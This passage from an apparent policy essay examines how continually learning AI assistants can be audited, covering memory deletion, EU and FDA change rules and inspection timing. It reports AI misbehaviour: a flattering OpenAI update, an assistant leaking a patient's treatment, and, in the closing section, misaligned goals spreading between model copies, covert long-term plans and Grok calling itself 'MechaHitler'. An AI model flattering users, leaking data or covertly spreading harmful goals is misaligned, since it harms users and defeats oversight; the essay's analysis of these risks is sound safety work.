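Even with good records, it may be hard to decide who is responsible. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that liability rules usually assume that someone made a decision. Here the vendor released an update, the firm let two clients share a memory, and an employee may have taught the assistant to reuse old figures. If the update came from pooled learning, the relevant example might have come from another company, which would probably object to an investigator reading it.

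Storage is a relatively small problem. If a vendor saved a 140-gigabyte checkpoint, the size of Llama 3 70B, every five hours, a year of checkpoints would fill about 245 terabytes. At a hypothetical price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing them would cost around $4,900 a month. Leading models may be much larger, but a big vendor could still afford it. Memory snapshots should take up less space because they are mostly text. Vendors have better reasons than storage costs to delete saved data, mainly that their customers want them to.

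### Deleted and hidden memories

When ChatGPT uses personal context, it may list sources below its response, such as an old chat or a saved memory. According to OpenAI, this list may not include every factor that shaped the response. The summary of what ChatGPT remembers can also omit details, including some from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. So a user who finds no relevant memory in either place can't conclude that memory didn't affect the response. OpenAI may have fuller internal records, but an outside auditor would need its cooperation to see them.

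Some evidence also disappears quickly. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. If a user stops ChatGPT from referring to past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from them for deletion within 30 days, though the chats remain. If the accounting firm had used ChatGPT and deleted the relevant memory in January, the log would probably be gone by April.

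ChatGPT's newer memory keeps rewriting its description of the user, so evidence can disappear even if nobody deletes anything. Some plans include a version history for saved memories, which would help an investigator much more than the latest summary.

Keeping everything forever would create a different danger. After an assistant reveals Patient A's diabetes treatment to another patient, Patient A may reasonably want the medical practice to delete her details from the assistant's memory. European data protection law gives people a right to erasure in many situations, with exceptions such as legal claims. Deleting her details protects her from another leak, but it may destroy the evidence that the assistant revealed her treatment.

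A reasonable compromise would be to remove the details from the assistant's memory immediately and keep a sealed copy, which only an investigator could open, for a fixed period. Ninety days would be long enough for the gap between January and early April, but not for a fault discovered in an annual review. The vendor could keep less sensitive records for longer, such as when the assistant retrieved an entry and which checkpoint it was using. An investigator could then establish that Patient A's entry had reached the model, even after the practice had erased its contents.

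Weight updates make it harder to honor deletion requests while keeping the system auditable. Deleting a conversation doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, but it does remove the easiest way to trace the resulting behavior to its source. If the vendor archives old checkpoints, it also keeps what those checkpoints learned from people who later asked for deletion.

### Rules that allow planned changes

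Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But according to the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

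This is a sensible way to avoid assessing 1,750 versions a year, but how well it works depends heavily on how specific the provider has to be. "The assistant will learn its users' preferences" could describe almost any change, including some bad ones. An auditor could test compliance with a plan that let the assistant learn definitions and report formats but not change its own permissions or the checks it performs.

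The rule also covers only high-risk uses, which include recruitment, managing workers and assessing creditworthiness. An assistant that screens job applicants would probably count, but one that drafts an accounting firm's reports probably wouldn't. For most of the listed uses other than biometrics, providers carry out the assessment themselves, so the company that wants to release a change would often decide whether its own plan allowed it.

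Most of the requirements aren't in force yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, applies them to the listed uses from December 2, 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. It leaves the rule on planned changes as it was. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, and lawmakers postponed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

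The European Union's transition rules for high-risk systems may leave a gap. A system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterward, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A vendor that releases a recruitment assistant in November 2027, before the requirements apply, could argue that years of learning from users haven't changed the assistant's design. A regulator might disagree, and the text doesn't clearly settle the question.

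The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed system for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, and once the agency has authorized it, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explicitly includes devices that update themselves automatically. Under this guidance, a plan has three parts:

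- A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol for developing and testing them, with criteria that each new version must meet.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests will limit those risks.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current version, calls for the same three elements. According to FDA slides on the guidance, the manufacturer should also assess the combined effect of its changes. This matters for learning systems because 100 small changes can each be acceptable and still add up to a bad one.

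When a manufacturer seeks approval for a new device because it resembles an older one, the agency normally requires a comparison with the older device as it was before any changes under the plan. This prevents a series of small declines from becoming the new standard.

If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA would generally treat the device as violating the law, and could ask a court to stop sales or have the device seized. The guidance isn't binding, but Congress wrote the plans into law in 2022.

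This approach works best for a device with a narrow job, such as software that detects tumors on scans, because the manufacturer can test each version on scans with known diagnoses. Nobody could list everything a general office assistant might learn. But a vendor could still commit to a protocol, such as comparing each version with the original on a fixed set of safety tests and returning to an earlier checkpoint if leaks or skipped checks became more common.

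The US government's newer arrangement for general AI models deals mainly with the time before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before they come out. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. Early access helps the government find dangerous abilities before anyone can misuse them. But a model updated every five hours could go through 144 versions in the 30 days after release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to publish information about the framework, so it's unclear whether any of those versions would need another review.

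### Inspections every month or quarter

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel argues that if governments want safety checks, they should inspect AI companies every month or quarter instead of focusing on the moment before release. He expects that moment to lose its meaning once models learn from millions of sessions a day.

Regular inspections would cover models that a company uses internally, sometimes for months before releasing them to the public. Inspectors could also examine how the company produces updates, including the data, the rewards and its response to earlier faults. For a product with thousands of versions, checking that process is probably more useful than testing any one version.

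Inspections that test only the current version would often miss short-lived faults, however. OpenAI's flattering update was in use for about five days. A monthly inspection at a random time would have about a one-in-six chance of falling within those days, and a quarterly inspection about one in 18. A fault that remained in the product would last about 15 days on average before a monthly inspection, or 46 days before a quarterly one. Inspectors therefore need archived checkpoints and logs to test the versions used between inspections. The company would still have to monitor its product every day.

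Developers should still test models before release, even if inspections continue afterward. A new model trained from scratch can gain far more ability at once than a small update adds, and if it can help someone attack a power grid, finding out a month later is too late. Even Cursor tests each checkpoint before users get it. Patel is right that one test isn't enough for a model that keeps learning, but the best time to look for sudden, severe dangers will probably still be just before a major release.

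Patel also thinks it is unwise to regulate now, because nobody knows what the technology will look like in even a year, and early laws could lock in an outdated approach. The worry is reasonable for a law that relies on a single test. Europe's experience partly supports it, since lawmakers had to postpone requirements whose supporting standards weren't ready.

But both European and American regulators wrote rules for learning systems before such systems were common. The FDA first described its change plans in 2019, received legal authority for them in 2022 and has since revised its guidance. The EU also amended its law, though that took time. The entrenchment argument is especially weak against rules on keeping records. An investigator will need the old checkpoint and the retrieved text whether assistants learn through notes or weights, and a company can't recreate them once it has deleted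 them.

### What companies report about change after release

Companies often publish their own assessments of a model's risks around the time they release it. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* examines whether these assessments discuss the danger that harmful goals could arise in a few copies of a model during use and spread to others. It found such discussion only in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. Google DeepMind's document for Gemini 3.1, xAI's for Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 didn't discuss it. Neither did Meta's report on Muse Spark, though it assessed the overall risk of losing control of the model.

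These companies have since released newer models, so their latest reports may differ. An omission doesn't mean that a model is dangerous, but a report that describes only a model's behavior before release gives a customer no reason to think the behavior will last.

Redwood Research largely agrees with Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic argued that Mythos wasn't good enough at long, secret plans to spread bad goals without someone noticing fairly quickly. This argument depends on a weakness that later models may not have. Redwood Research also doubts that a company can rely on earlier models having caused no trouble, because newer models are more capable. It cites as a warning sign the period when xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, and interprets this as a trait that spread between copies through public posts.

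Redwood Research's main criticism of Anthropic is that the discussion of spreading goals had little apparent influence on the rest of the report. The sections on overall risk didn't mention it and seemed to be based on the assumption that the model's motivations would stay as they were at release. Redwood Research recommends that Anthropic treat the spread of bad goals as a separate risk and assess how stable a model's motivations are during use. For an assistant that learns, the company could include in this assessment how long it expects its test results to remain valid and what kinds of changes would prompt a retest.
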